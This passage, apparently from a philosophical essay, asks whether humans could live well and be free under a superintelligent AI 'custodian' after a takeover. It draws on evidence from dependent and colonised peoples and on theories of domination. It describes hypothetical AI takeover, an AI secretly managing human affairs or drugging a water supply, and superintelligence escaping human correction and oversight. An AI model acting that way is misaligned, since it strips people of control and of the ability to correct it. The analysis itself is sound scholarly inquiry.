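An AI that gave people small freedoms would have to keep giving them, though, because freedoms that depend on someone else's goodwill may do harm when they stop. In a similar experiment, Richard Schulz let some nursing-home residents decide when student visitors came and how long they stayed. These residents did better than those whose visits came at random, but so did a group who couldn't choose the times but knew them in advance. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up in 1978, both groups that had benefited had declined sharply after the visits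 ended, while the others had stayed stable.

### Marienthal, Whitehall and a thousand dollars a month

The classic study of people who lose their purpose is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. The textile mill in Marienthal, an Austrian village of 478 families, had closed, and about three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment relief. People did less even though they had more free time. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Men stood about in the street and could hardly account for their time. The researchers classed 69% of the families as resigned and 23% as unbroken.

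But Marienthal was also very poor, and the relief payments ran out. Families with more money kept up their spirits better, and the study had no comparison village where people had lost their work but kept their incomes. It is therefore a better guide to a reserve where people live badly than to the managed society. Jahoda later argued that, besides providing pay, a job structures the day, brings people into contact with others, gives them status and involves them in a shared purpose. A custodian could arrange most of these other benefits without employing anyone.

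The Whitehall studies followed British civil servants, who had secure jobs and were seldom poor. In the first study, which began in 1967 and covered about 18,000 men, men in the lowest grade died of heart disease at more than three times the rate of those in the highest. In Whitehall II, which enrolled 10,308 men and women from 1985, participants said how much control they had over their work. Bosma and colleagues reported in 1997 that people with little control on two occasions three years apart had nearly twice the odds of later heart disease as people with a lot of control both times.

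Later work made the link look weaker. Anne Case and Christina Paxson found in 2011 that the civil servants' health predicted their later grade, but their grade did not predict their later health, which suggests that some stayed in low grades because they were already unwell. In 2012, Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on nearly 200,000 Europeans and found that job strain (high demands and little control) went with a 23% higher risk of heart disease. In the unpublished data they collected, the figure was only 16%.

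This evidence transfers poorly to custody. The managed society has no deadlines or overbearing managers, and a superintelligence could presumably prevent heart disease whatever caused it. If powerlessness harmed people only by causing heart disease, preventing the disease would answer the whole objection.

Recent cash-transfer trials test the effects of providing for people rather than giving them control. OpenResearch, a non-profit, gave about 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of about 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payment was worth 40% of the average recipient's household income at the start. *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, by one of the researchers, reports that several measures of well-being improved in the first year but not in the second or third. Karoub (2024), in *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed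 income programs*, describes the same pattern for stress and mental health and says the money had no effect on self-reported physical health.

The fading could be hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to good fortune and return to their earlier level of happiness. The researcher stresses that it could have many other causes. The trial began during the pandemic, when extra money may have mattered more, and incomes later rose in both groups, so the payments made less of a difference. A superintelligence could also solve problems such as chronic illness and a lack of childcare, which OpenResearch itself said cash alone cannot solve, in a passage quoted by Futurism.

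These recipients gained choices without losing any, so the trial can't show how people would react to losing control. If its results do reflect adaptation, they are a reason to doubt that abundance alone would keep people delighted for centuries, and also that people would grieve over lost power for that long, since people adapt to bad changes as well as good ones.

### Contentment that the custodian produces

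If people in the managed society were still unhappy, the AI could treat them to make them content. Whether their contentment would then count in favour of custody is an extreme form of an old problem about adaptive preferences. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, uses the term for cases where people perpetuate their own oppression and deprivation or content themselves with them. The stock example of such adaptation is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

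Critics object to such preferences for different reasons. Jon Elster charged that they are not autonomous, as Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry that people can be satisfied in objectively bad circumstances. Nussbaum points out that many women throughout history have not wanted things she considers central to a good human life, and concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy.

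In *Which Problem of Adaptation?*, Van der Deijl (2017) separates two arguments behind the worry about people who are satisfied but deprived. The first, about value, is that people may really be happy and still lack other things that matter. The second, about measurement, is that people who have lowered their standards may rate their lives nine out of ten when they would once have rated the same lives five. An AI that could examine brains directly might solve the measurement problem, but that would not settle the dispute about value.

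Discounting people's contentment has its own dangers. Khader warns that calling adaptive preferences a failure of autonomy encourages outsiders to ignore what deprived people say about their own lives. And many adaptive preferences are sensible. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess isn't deceiving herself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) proposes using a person's own appraisal of an adaptation to judge whether it is rational, and the runner can look at how her tastes changed and be glad of it.

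That test works well for some cases in custody. Suppose a woman is so bitter about the end of human self-government that she can't enjoy her children, and she asks the AI for a drug to ease it. Her relief should count in full, just as it would if she took an antidepressant today. It is different if the AI puts the same drug in the water supply. People might approve afterwards, but the drug would have caused their approval. Greenblatt's view that rewiring people's brains amounts to killing them seems right for a total change of personality but much too strong for a milder mood.

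Children born in custody are a harder case, because the AI might choose their temperament before birth, leaving no earlier self whose judgment could settle the question. However, people who are naturally cheerful today didn't choose their temperament either, and nobody discounts their happiness. It is hard to see why happiness should be worth less to the person who has it because an AI selected the genes. The stronger objection is to a temperament that stops people from noticing or minding when something is wrong, such as a painful illness that the AI could cure but doesn't.

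## How have dependent and subjugated peoples fared?

Whole peoples have survived for generations under a stronger power that claimed to act for their good. Their experience is closer to AI custody than that of nursing-home residents or civil servants, who lack control over parts of their own lives but belong to a society that still governs itself. Indigenous peoples in North America and Australia lived under such a power for much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Officials decided where they could live, how they could earn a living and who would raise their children. Some communities have since regained a good deal of self-government, so researchers can compare them with others that have less.

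### A ward and its guardian

In 1828, Georgia began passing laws to divide the Cherokee nation's territory among its counties, annul Cherokee law and make it a crime for the Cherokee to govern themselves. The Cherokee had a written constitution, courts, schools and farms, as well as treaties in which the United States guaranteed their land. They asked the president to enforce the treaties, and they sued after he replied that he had no power to protect them against Georgia's laws.

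In *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall of the U.S. Supreme Court called Native American tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States with "that of a ward to his guardian". He wrote that they looked to the government for protection and relied on "its kindness and its power". But he held that the Cherokee had no right to bring the case because they were not a foreign state, and the court dismissed it. Even if Georgia had wronged them and was about to do worse, he wrote, the court could not help.

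A court oversees an ordinary guardian and can dismiss him, and a child's wardship ends when the child grows up. The Cherokee had neither safeguard, and those with power over them stood to gain from keeping them as they were. Justice William Johnson, who also voted against the Cherokee, remarked that every step from hunting towards settled farming weakened the states' hopes of getting the land, because hunters move on when the game runs out and farmers do not.

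A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the court recognised the tribes as distinct political communities with a right to govern themselves. The ruling made little practical difference. In 1838, soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died in the camps or on the way. People under AI custody could also have strong legal rights that made little difference, because nobody could make the AI respect them.

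### Rations, permits and boarding schools

On the Great Plains, guardianship meant control of daily life. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) reports that after the bison that had fed Native nations disappeared in the early 1880s, government food supplies were inadequate or never came. Some communities ate horses, mules and old clothing to avoid starving. People generally needed an official's permission to leave the reservation, and the law did not confirm their freedom of movement until 1940. The government supported almost nothing except farming, which many of these nations had little experience of.

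The government also sent children to boarding schools, where staff cut their hair and punished them for speaking their own languages. Richard Henry Pratt, who founded the best known of these schools in 1879, described the aim as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man." From 1893, officials could withhold rations from parents who kept their children at home. A federal investigation completed in 2024 identified at least 973 children who had died at the schools.

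Australian governments called their control over Aboriginal people "protection". An 1869 law in Victoria gave a board power over where Aboriginal people lived and worked, what happened to their wages and who looked after their children. The other colonies later passed similar laws. *Bringing Them Home*, the report of a 1997 national inquiry, estimated that between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children were taken from their families from 1910 to 1970.

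People who did well under supervision were not freed from it. At Coranderrk, a station near Melbourne, the residents built a farm that grew prize-winning hops, and they repeatedly petitioned the government to let them run it without the board. An 1886 law then forced many younger people of mixed descent off the stations, and Coranderrk lost much of its workforce.

Many of the officials and teachers involved probably believed they were rescuing people. This belief did not help the children much, because the officials and teachers were wrong about what was good for them and the parents could not overrule those decisions.

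### The Crow after the bison

Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow nation in Montana, told his biographer that when the buffalo went away, "the hearts of my people fell to the ground". He added, "After this nothing happened." The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote *Radical Hope* (2006) about that remark, which is puzzling because a great deal happened to Plenty Coups afterwards. He farmed, negotiated with politicians in Washington and lived until 1932.

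Lear thinks Plenty Coups may have meant it almost literally. Crow life had revolved around hunting and war, and people understood what they did by how it contributed to them. In battle, a warrior might plant a stick in the ground to mark a point from which he would not retreat. After the United States confined the Crow to a reservation and ended war between tribes, a man could still plant a stick, but it could no longer mark such a point. Even cooking changed, because meals had once prepared people for the hunt or for battle and now only kept them alive. On this reading, the Crow lost the standards by which someone could succeed or fail at being a Crow, as well as their favourite activities.

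Lear's reading relies heavily on one sentence, which reached print through interpreters and a white author, and Lear offers the reading only as something Plenty Coups could have meant. Plenty Coups might simply have been heartbroken. But the kind of loss Lear describes is possible whatever Plenty Coups meant, and parts of it would probably recur under custody. A parliament in the managed society could hold a passionate debate on humanity's future, and the speeches would be much like pushing that stick into an empty field. Parents, cooks and musicians would lose much less. Hunting and war had given a point to almost everything else the Crow did, and modern societies do not depend on any single activity to that extent.

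Plenty Coups responded with what Lear, in his title, calls radical hope. As a boy he had dreamed of a storm that flattened a forest and left one tree standing, the home of the chickadee, a bird that listens and learns from others. His elders took this to mean that the Crow could survive if they learned from the whites. He came to believe that a good life would be possible after the disaster, although he couldn't yet have said what it would consist of. Lear argues that this hope was reasonable and not just wishful thinking.

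### What losing the bison cost

The number of bison fell from about 8 million to fewer than 500 in under two decades. In 1871, European tanners had found a way to make commercial leather from the hides, and American commanders encouraged the killing because they thought it would force Native people to settle on reservations. Feir and colleagues measured the damage by comparing Native nations that had relied on the bison with those that never had.

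The anthropologist Franz Boas and his team recorded the heights of nearly 9,000 Native Americans from around 1890 to 1903. Before the slaughter of the bison, people in the bison nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than people in other nations. Among people born after it, nearly all of that advantage was gone. In the 1900 census, mothers from the bison nations who were born after the slaughter began had lost about 16 percentage points more of their children, and working-age men were less likely to report an occupation. From 1945 to 2019, average income on the bison nations' reservations was about 25% lower than on other reservations. The gap was $3,100 a year, when the average income was under $12,000, and it did not close.

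The height data have weaknesses because Boas did not choose people at random and estimates for particular birth years are imprecise. But the child deaths and incomes support the same conclusion, and differences in geography, land quality, wars or later self-government did not explain the income gap.

All the nations in the comparison lived under the same federal government, so the 25% gap reflects the effect of losing a livelihood on top of being ruled. Much of the gap seems to have persisted because people had too little capital to start again. Bison nations that were closer to banks in 1870 moved into other work more easily, and their incomes caught up further. An AI running a managed society could quickly replace a lost livelihood. On a reserve, if the takeover had destroyed farmland or fisheries and the AI ignored the consequences, people might still be poorer for it five generations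 later.

### Self-government and income

Since 1975, and more thoroughly since 1988, US law has let tribes take over programmes that federal agencies used to run on their reservations. Cornell and Kalt (2010), in *American Indian Self-Determination*, call this the only policy that has made significant progress against poor conditions in Native communities. They belong to the Harvard Project, which has studied tribal government for decades.

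*American Indian Self-Determination Through Self-Governance* (Kalt, 2022) reports that real income per person among Native Americans on reservations outside Alaska and Hawaii rose by 61% after 1989, compared with 17% for Americans in general. The share of reservation families with children living in poverty fell from 47.3% to 23.5%.

Casinos are an obvious alternative explanation, because tribes gained the right to open them at about the same time. They account for some of the growth. In the 1990s, according to Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, income per person rose by 36% on reservations with casinos and 21% on those without. But 21% was still nearly twice the national rate of 11% that ICT's *Gaming just part of self-rule revival* gives for the same decade. (The casino tribes' own trade association helped to fund the underlying Harvard study, though it had no editorial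 control.)

Growth rates also make gains look larger for people who start out very poor. According to ICT, income per person in 2000 was $7,942 for Native Americans on reservations and $21,587 for the country as a whole. The growth rates imply that the average American gained about $2,100 over the decade and the average reservation resident about $2,000, so the gap in dollars grew slightly. Akee, Moreno and Medford found in *Social and Economic Changes in American Indian Reservations* that family and child poverty rates on reservations in 2020 were still more than double the national rates.

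Kalt's own figures suggest that "the only policy that has ever worked" is too strong. Reservation poverty fell in the 1970s, when federal agencies ran nearly everything and had growing budgets. It rose again in the 1980s after Congress cut those budgets. So provision by outsiders did help while they kept funding it. A custodian with unlimited wealth would have no budget crisis, but people would be just as exposed to a change in its priorities.

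A better test of control itself would compare reservations that faced similar conditions but different amounts of supervision. *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations* (Frye and Parker, 2021) comes close, using a 1934 law that placed some reservations under more federal oversight than others. In 2016, the reservations with more autonomy had incomes 12–15% higher, after accounting for income differences in the 1930s. Their incomes also varied more, with a greater risk of doing badly. Tribes had voted on whether to accept the law, so those that stayed out may already have been more confident or better organised.

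Even if autonomy caused the whole difference, it probably helped because local people knew their own circumstances better than officials in Washington and had more reason to care about the results. A superintelligence would presumably know more about a town's economy than the town council did. The income studies are therefore strong evidence against being ruled by distant and mediocre officials, but much weaker evidence against being ruled by others in general.

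### Self-government and youth suicide

Much of what people might suffer from losing control doesn't show up in their income. The psychologists Chandler and Lalonde studied suicide in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia, first for 1987 to 1992 and then for 1993 to 2000. They suspected that young people are at greater risk when their community has lost its connection to its past and future. To test this, they counted signs that a community was keeping or rebuilding that connection, such as self-government, land claims, cultural facilities and control of schools, health care and policing.

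Self-government had the strongest association with lower youth suicide in the earlier period. The yearly rate was 18 per 100,000 in communities that had it and 121 in those that didn't. Among all young people in the province, the rate was 24. Each of the other signs was also associated with a lower rate, and no young person died by suicide in any community with all six. Results were similar in the second period. By contrast, suicide was only slightly less common in better-off communities, with a correlation of 0.11 that could easily have arisen by chance.

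The numbers behind these rates are small. About 18,000 First Nations people aged 15 to 24 lived in the province, and 97 of them died by suicide in the earlier period. Only two of those deaths were in self-governing communities, which would have had about 12 if deaths had been spread in proportion to population. A gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000, so it probably reflects a real difference. Another of the study's best-known findings, that more than half the communities had no youth suicides, is less informative. With 97 deaths among 196 communities, roughly that many would have had none by chance.

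It is also unclear whether self-government itself protected people. Nearly every community that had won it also had most of the other signs, and had been pursuing land claims for years. A community with trusted leaders and strong families may be better at both negotiating with governments and looking after its teenagers. Chandler and Lalonde accept that some unknown third factor could explain both self-government and the protection.

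If the link is causal, even comfortable custody is worrying, because money did not seem to fix the problem. But a custodian could allow most of what the research measured. An AI managing everything else could still let people on the reserve run their own schools and clinics. None of these communities controlled Canada's foreign policy, yet some had low suicide rates.

### Casino payments to Cherokee families

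The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, many of whose ancestors avoided the removal of 1838, opened a casino in North Carolina in 1996. The tribe began sharing the profits among all its members, who each received an average of at least $5,000 a year. Psychiatric researchers had already been following 1,420 children in the area for several years, about a quarter of them American Indian, so they could see how the children fared when the payments began.

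Early results were encouraging. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of cash-transfer research, reports that psychiatric symptoms fell among Native American children whose families the money lifted out of poverty and stayed high among those who remained poor. *Parents' incomes and children's outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) found that an extra $4,000 a year gave children in the poorest households about one more year of education and cut their chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%. Better parenting seems to have been part of the reason.

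In *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022) followed 1,266 of the participants to ages 25 and 30. After adjusting for differences in childhood, they found that those whose families had received payments had about a third as many symptoms of anxiety as their non-Indian neighbours and half as many of depression, and were in better physical health. The early follow-ups had found no effect on anxiety or depression, according to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, so either the payments took years to help or something else caused the difference.

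Several causes are possible, since only tribal members got the money and the tribe spent the other half of the casino's proceeds on the community. The most useful comparison is therefore among the Cherokee children. They all belonged to the same self-governing tribe, but the youngest spent six years of childhood in a family that received payments and the oldest only two. Those who lived at home with the payments for longer tended to have better mental health as adults. This is good evidence that provision helps people even when it gives them no additional control.

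The benefits also lasted much longer than the gains in well-being in OpenResearch's trial. The Cherokee payments had no end date and went to everyone. They came from a business that the recipients owned, which may have made the money feel like income rather than charity. A custodian could easily make its payments permanent and universal, but it could not honestly present them as income from something the recipients owned.

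### Which of these harms would custody repeat?

These peoples suffered several harms at once, and AI custody need not repeat them all. Humans would be dispossessed at the takeover. The loss would be far larger than any in history if it includes the galaxies humans might have settled, though nobody has lived there, so it would differ from losing a homeland. The AI could choose whether to leave people poor. Poverty could persist on the reserve but would not exist in the managed society.

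The effect of contempt is harder to judge because no study here separates it from other factors. Justice Johnson wrote of peoples "so low in the grade of organized society", and the boarding schools taught children that their parents' way of life was worthless. An AI could rule without holding such beliefs. But it would be right to think itself more capable than people, and that could also be painful for them. The Cherokee could point to their constitution and courts as proof that Georgia was wrong about them, but people would have no such reply to a superintelligence.

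The remaining harm is the loss of control itself, the only one that every form of custody must include. The best evidence on it is the income gap Frye and Parker report and the suicide rates in British Columbia, but neither fully separates the effects of control from those of the qualities that help a community win it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In some respects this history is too gloomy a guide to AI custody. Colonial governments wanted people's land, and often their labour, so they gained from treating them badly. They were also often incompetent, and would have struggled to feed everyone on the Plains even if they had tried harder. An established AI would not have the same motive or limits. People in its custody would also have no free nation living next door. Part of the bitterness of reservation life must have come from seeing other people vote, travel and prosper on land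 that the reservation's residents had recently lost.

In other respects the history is too hopeful. Indigenous peoples faced rulers of the same species, who were no cleverer and claimed to believe in justice. The Cherokee hired a former US attorney general to argue their case. The Crow bargained with the army by fighting alongside it. When federal agencies were slow to give up power in the 1980s, tribes complained to Congress, and Congress changed the law. Over about a century the rulers died, their grandchildren came to feel ashamed, and Indigenous peoples regained some of what had been taken, a recovery that AI custody excludes by definition.

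The evidence also has a survivorship bias. Some peoples did not survive colonial rule, so lessons drawn from those that did leave out the worst outcomes.

### Was survival worth having?

Nobody seems to have surveyed the descendants of these peoples on whether it would have been better for their ancestors to have died out, and most would rightly find the question offensive. But their behaviour makes it fairly clear that they don't think so. The US census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900. In 2020, 9.7 million people identified themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or together with another race, although a good part of the increase comes from changes in how people describe themselves. Communities have spent decades in court over land and have worked to revive languages that schools once punished children for speaking, which people don't usually do to continue something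 they regard as worse than nothing.

Many of them still object to their lack of power. In 2017, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander delegates issued the Uluru Statement from the Heart, which describes "the torment of our powerlessness" and asks for a constitutional voice in Australia's government. Voters rejected the proposal in 2023 by about 60% to 40%. But the statement also expresses pride in a culture that has lasted more than 60,000 years. The delegates wanted better lives for their peoples and gave no hint that they regretted having survived.

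People may find that verdict easier to reach today because their communities have regained some control, along with land, rights and income. That can't be the whole explanation. In 1900, when the Native population was near its lowest and few people expected things to improve, Native families were still raising children, and many evidently thought it worth doing. Some may have been hoping that their people would one day be free again. Under AI custody that hope would be false, whether or not anyone knew it.

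Plenty Coups hoped for a good life of a kind he could not yet picture, and an AI might provide that without giving up control. The Cherokee who went to court in 1831 wanted a guardian that had to answer to somebody, and no one in AI custody could have that.

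## Can people be free if a superintelligence could overrule them?

A superintelligence that could overrule people might rarely do so. It would mostly leave people on the reserve alone, and its rules in the managed society might be lighter than those of a modern state, with no taxes or conscription. Whether these people would be free depends on whether freedom means that nobody interferes with them or that nobody has the power to interfere.

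### Freedom from interference and freedom from domination

*Digital Domination* (2025) explains that Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century philosopher, used the term "negative liberty" for the absence of restraints on what a person does. By that standard, people on the reserve would be about as free as anyone has ever been. A farmer there could marry, publish and worship as she liked. She could not leave the planet or build a superintelligence, but no farmer has yet been able to do either.

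Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think this misses the main thing wrong with slavery. A slave with an indulgent master might never be beaten or even given an unwelcome order, but everything he did would still depend on his master's permission. Philip Pettit, who has done the most to develop this idea in recent decades, says such a master dominates the slave. In the definition Sparrow quotes from Pettit's 1997 book, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

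In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and misleading someone about it as interference. An AI that steered people with false statistics would therefore interfere with them, as would one that locked them in. Interference is arbitrary when the agent can interfere or not as it pleases, without any control by the people affected. It need not be foolish or unfair. A judge who sends a burglar to prison interferes with him drastically, but she does not dominate him if the law and the appeal courts control what she can do.

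The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He imagines an employer who could fire people for speaking for or against the government but lets them say whatever they like at election time. Pettit argues that the employees lack liberty, despite having plenty of latitude, because they can speak only with the employer's permission.

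On this theory, power stops being arbitrary when the people under it can effectively contest how it is used. Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", by which people are secure enough if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. How they feel doesn't affect the result. A slave brave enough not to cringe before his master still fails the test, because he has good reason to fear him.

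People can live under domination without knowing it. If a benevolent AI had secretly managed human affairs since 1800, as in the earlier example, nobody since then would have been fully free in Pettit's sense. If only interference makes people less free, their freedom would depend on what the AI had actually done.

### Why kindness would not be enough

Sparrow applies this theory to a friendly superintelligence. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

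1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free if another agent can interfere in their important choices at will.
3. A superintelligence could do this to everyone, however friendly it was.
4. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Someone might object that a friendly AI would interfere only when it was in people's interests, but Sparrow answers that a dictator who does the same is still a dictator. A more promising design, which he thinks has some merit, would have the AI ask people what they want and then do it, like a very good civil service. But he argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it listens to its citizens and they can stop it when it fails to convince them, by overthrowing it if necessary. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would have a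 say only as long as it chose to listen.

Sparrow's argument applies even to an AI that is certain never to want to hurt anyone, because people would remain subject to its will as long as it could hurt them if it wanted to. To leave people free, it would have to be *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a machine, or that it would count as a genuine agent. If its motives could never change, any mistake it made about people's interests would also be permanent.

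An AI that will never want to harm people differs very little from one that is unable to want to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit accepts that an inner limit can reduce domination, but only if it disables the agent as a deep-seated neurosis does, so good character isn't enough. Two societies managed by AIs could therefore have identical histories for five billion years, with people free in one and dominated in the other, because of a difference in the AIs' psychology that never showed. The distinction makes sense, but it is hard to believe that much of the value of people's lives could depend on it.

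One could also deny that an AI can dominate anyone. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated systems have no will or intentions, so on Pettit's definition they dominate nobody. This fits a traffic camera, which drivers have no reason to flatter. But Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them, and a superintelligence would easily qualify, conscious or not. Sparks and Jayaram also note that people feel uneasy about rule by machines even where no will is involved, and that theories of domination struggle to explain why. Some of the unease about custody may have the same source.

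### Giants, carers and governments

If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then domination seems to be everywhere already. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give the examples of gentle giants, who could overpower almost anyone they met, and carers, who could throw their patients downstairs. Any group of neighbours could also gang up on the person next door. If all of these people dominate others, domination is too common to be a serious complaint, and AI custody would be just one more case of it.

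Republican theorists reply that a giant who would go to prison for assault can't commit it at will. Pettit adds that neighbours who have never organised could become an agent with power over others, but aren't one yet. Neither reply applies to an AI custodian, which would already have its power and would face no penalty for using it.

Governments are a closer comparison, since no citizen alone can stop one. Pettit says a state dominates its citizens if it can keep them inside its borders against their will, single some of them out for worse treatment, or impose whatever laws it likes. Constitutions, independent courts, elections and protests can limit all these powers. When the limits work well, a woman who objects to a new prison behind her house has good reason to see it as tough luck rather than the result of a hostile will.

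An AI custodian would have all of those powers. It might let people go where they liked, treat everyone alike and consult them about the laws, but it could stop whenever it chose. If it refused the same woman more land, she might be right to trust that the refusal was fair. But her trust would depend entirely on the AI's character, because no independent procedure would ensure that an AI that disliked her gave the same answer.

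Many real states fail Pettit's test badly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees. So how much freedom people would lose under custody depends on how much they had before. A dissident in a police state might find the managed society a great relief because she would face far less interference and about as much domination, though she could no longer hope that the regime would one day fall.

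### Complaints that nobody can enforce

A well-meaning custodian could set up courts and ombudsmen to hear complaints against itself. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that these would work, even in an arrangement much milder than custody. Rost considers a superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions may suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do the job.

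He judges this arrangement on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct it or shut it down), non-domination, whether it leaves to lower levels of government what they can handle, and resilience. He finds structural failures in all but accountability and corrigibility, whose problems he thinks better technology might solve.

His comparison with central banks shows the problem. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with the help of their own economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If the bank is secretive, they can still replace the governor, so one check can make up for the weakness of another. With a superintelligence, all the checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge what it has done, so the checks fail together. The overseers can't tell whether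 its explanation is true or whether another policy would have worked better, and they might need its help even to choose a measure of its performance.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. He expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be of the second kind. That is plausible for decisions about the economy of a whole planet, but people can contest many decisions without following the reasoning behind them. A patient doesn't need medical training to object that a surgeon amputated the wrong leg. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes. People in the managed society could likewise tell the AI that a school was miserable or a drug made them sick, and it might fix the problem within the hour, but they could not force it to.

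Rost took his standards from theories of democracy, but he argues that this didn't guarantee his conclusion, because the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and central banks largely pass the test of accountability. He also concludes that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody has yet worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of a vastly superior mind. If he is right, we should be a little less confident than Sparrow that the theory's conclusions about slaves and masters apply unchanged to people and a superintelligence.

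### The same argument about God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether this would be so bad. An all-powerful, perfectly good God could also interfere in anybody's choices at will, and people could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow's argument succeeds, it seems that people should want God not to exist. Many believers would find this conclusion absurd, as would atheists who wish God existed.

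Luck responds by arguing that people should want "optimal" freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom is as much as they can have while something remains able to interfere when that is the right thing to do. In one of Luck's examples, a friendly AI makes people so rich and decadent that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. They will destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless the AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. The future in which the AI stops them is clearly better, even though people in it are less free.

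The parallel with God is imperfect. On the account that Luck borrows from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, God *cannot* do wrong, because God's goodness follows from perfect knowledge and perfect freedom. A republican could say that this kind of inner limit removes domination, and that no AI produced by training would have it. But if an agent that nobody controls can leave people free because it is necessarily good, then motives matter to freedom, and it is harder to insist that an extremely reliable AI is no better than a whimsical one.

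Some people accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. People who do want God to exist may be hoping for justice or an afterlife, and still regard losing their independence as a real drawback. Luck's argument shows that domination can be worth accepting, but not that it has no drawbacks.

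The aliens example also justifies much less than custody. It supports a power to prevent atrocities, which a "Gatekeeper" with a slightly wider role could exercise without owning the galaxies or writing anybody's laws. Luck also points out that parents dominate their children and that most people think they should. But children grow up, and Luck does not claim that adults are like children in the relevant way. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power, and claims only that if it were, and its existence were still bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason.

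### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. He argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a claim not to stand below anyone else in a social hierarchy, and that this claim explains common objections to paternalism and arbitrary rule better than freedom does. Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, explains that such hierarchies can consist of unequal power, authority or regard. They are less objectionable when they are brief, easy to leave or limited in scope, or when the people involved are equals in another relationship. For example, a referee has authority over a footballer for ninety minutes, but they can meet as equals afterwards.

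Custody would be permanent, inescapable and almost unlimited in scope, so it looks like the steepest hierarchy imaginable. But *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny, 2025) says that only "natural individuals" can be superior or inferior to each other. It contrasts people with states and other collective bodies, and doesn't discuss AI. If an AI isn't a natural individual, then on this view people in its custody would have no superior. Custody might even improve their position by abolishing hierarchies among humans, since no landlord, general or president could rule anyone without the AI's consent. It seems odd, though, for so much to depend on whether a mind is natural. An artificial mind that judges people, gives them orders and thinks little of them seems quite capable of being their superior.

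Pettit objects that Kolodny's theory makes the problem too easy to solve. As Pettit reads it, one person is another's inferior only if the stronger one uses or welcomes their power, or the weaker one submits with fear or gratitude. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give the husband power over his wife. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps even regretted his power, Nora would no longer be his inferior in Kolodny's sense, but he would still dominate her. Pettit also dislikes the implication that Nora could blame herself for not being defiant enough.

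An AI that took no pride in its position, rarely used its power and wanted no thanks could therefore remove much of what Kolodny objects to, at least on Pettit's reading. Pettit's own objection would remain, because only a change in who holds power could meet it.

### What powerless people could still do

People who call custody "disempowerment" may have different losses in mind. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts by distinguishing power *over* others from power *to* do things. He uses "domination" for illegitimate power over people, "incapacitation" for the loss of their capacity to build flourishing lives, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

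When one party gains power over another, the other loses, but one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and her patients also become able to do more. An AI could likewise gain enormous abilities while ordinary people gained some too.

| | Reserve | Managed society | Study population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the AI interfere at will? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
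| Can people build good lives? | About as well as now, but with no help in a disaster | Probably better than now | Depends on the study |
| Can people direct civilisation? | No | No | No |

Only the middle row varies, and it covers most of daily life. A woman in the managed society might live for centuries, learn a dozen languages and never have to stay in a job or a marriage for the money. It would be strange to call her simply powerless, even though she could do nothing about who controlled the galaxies.

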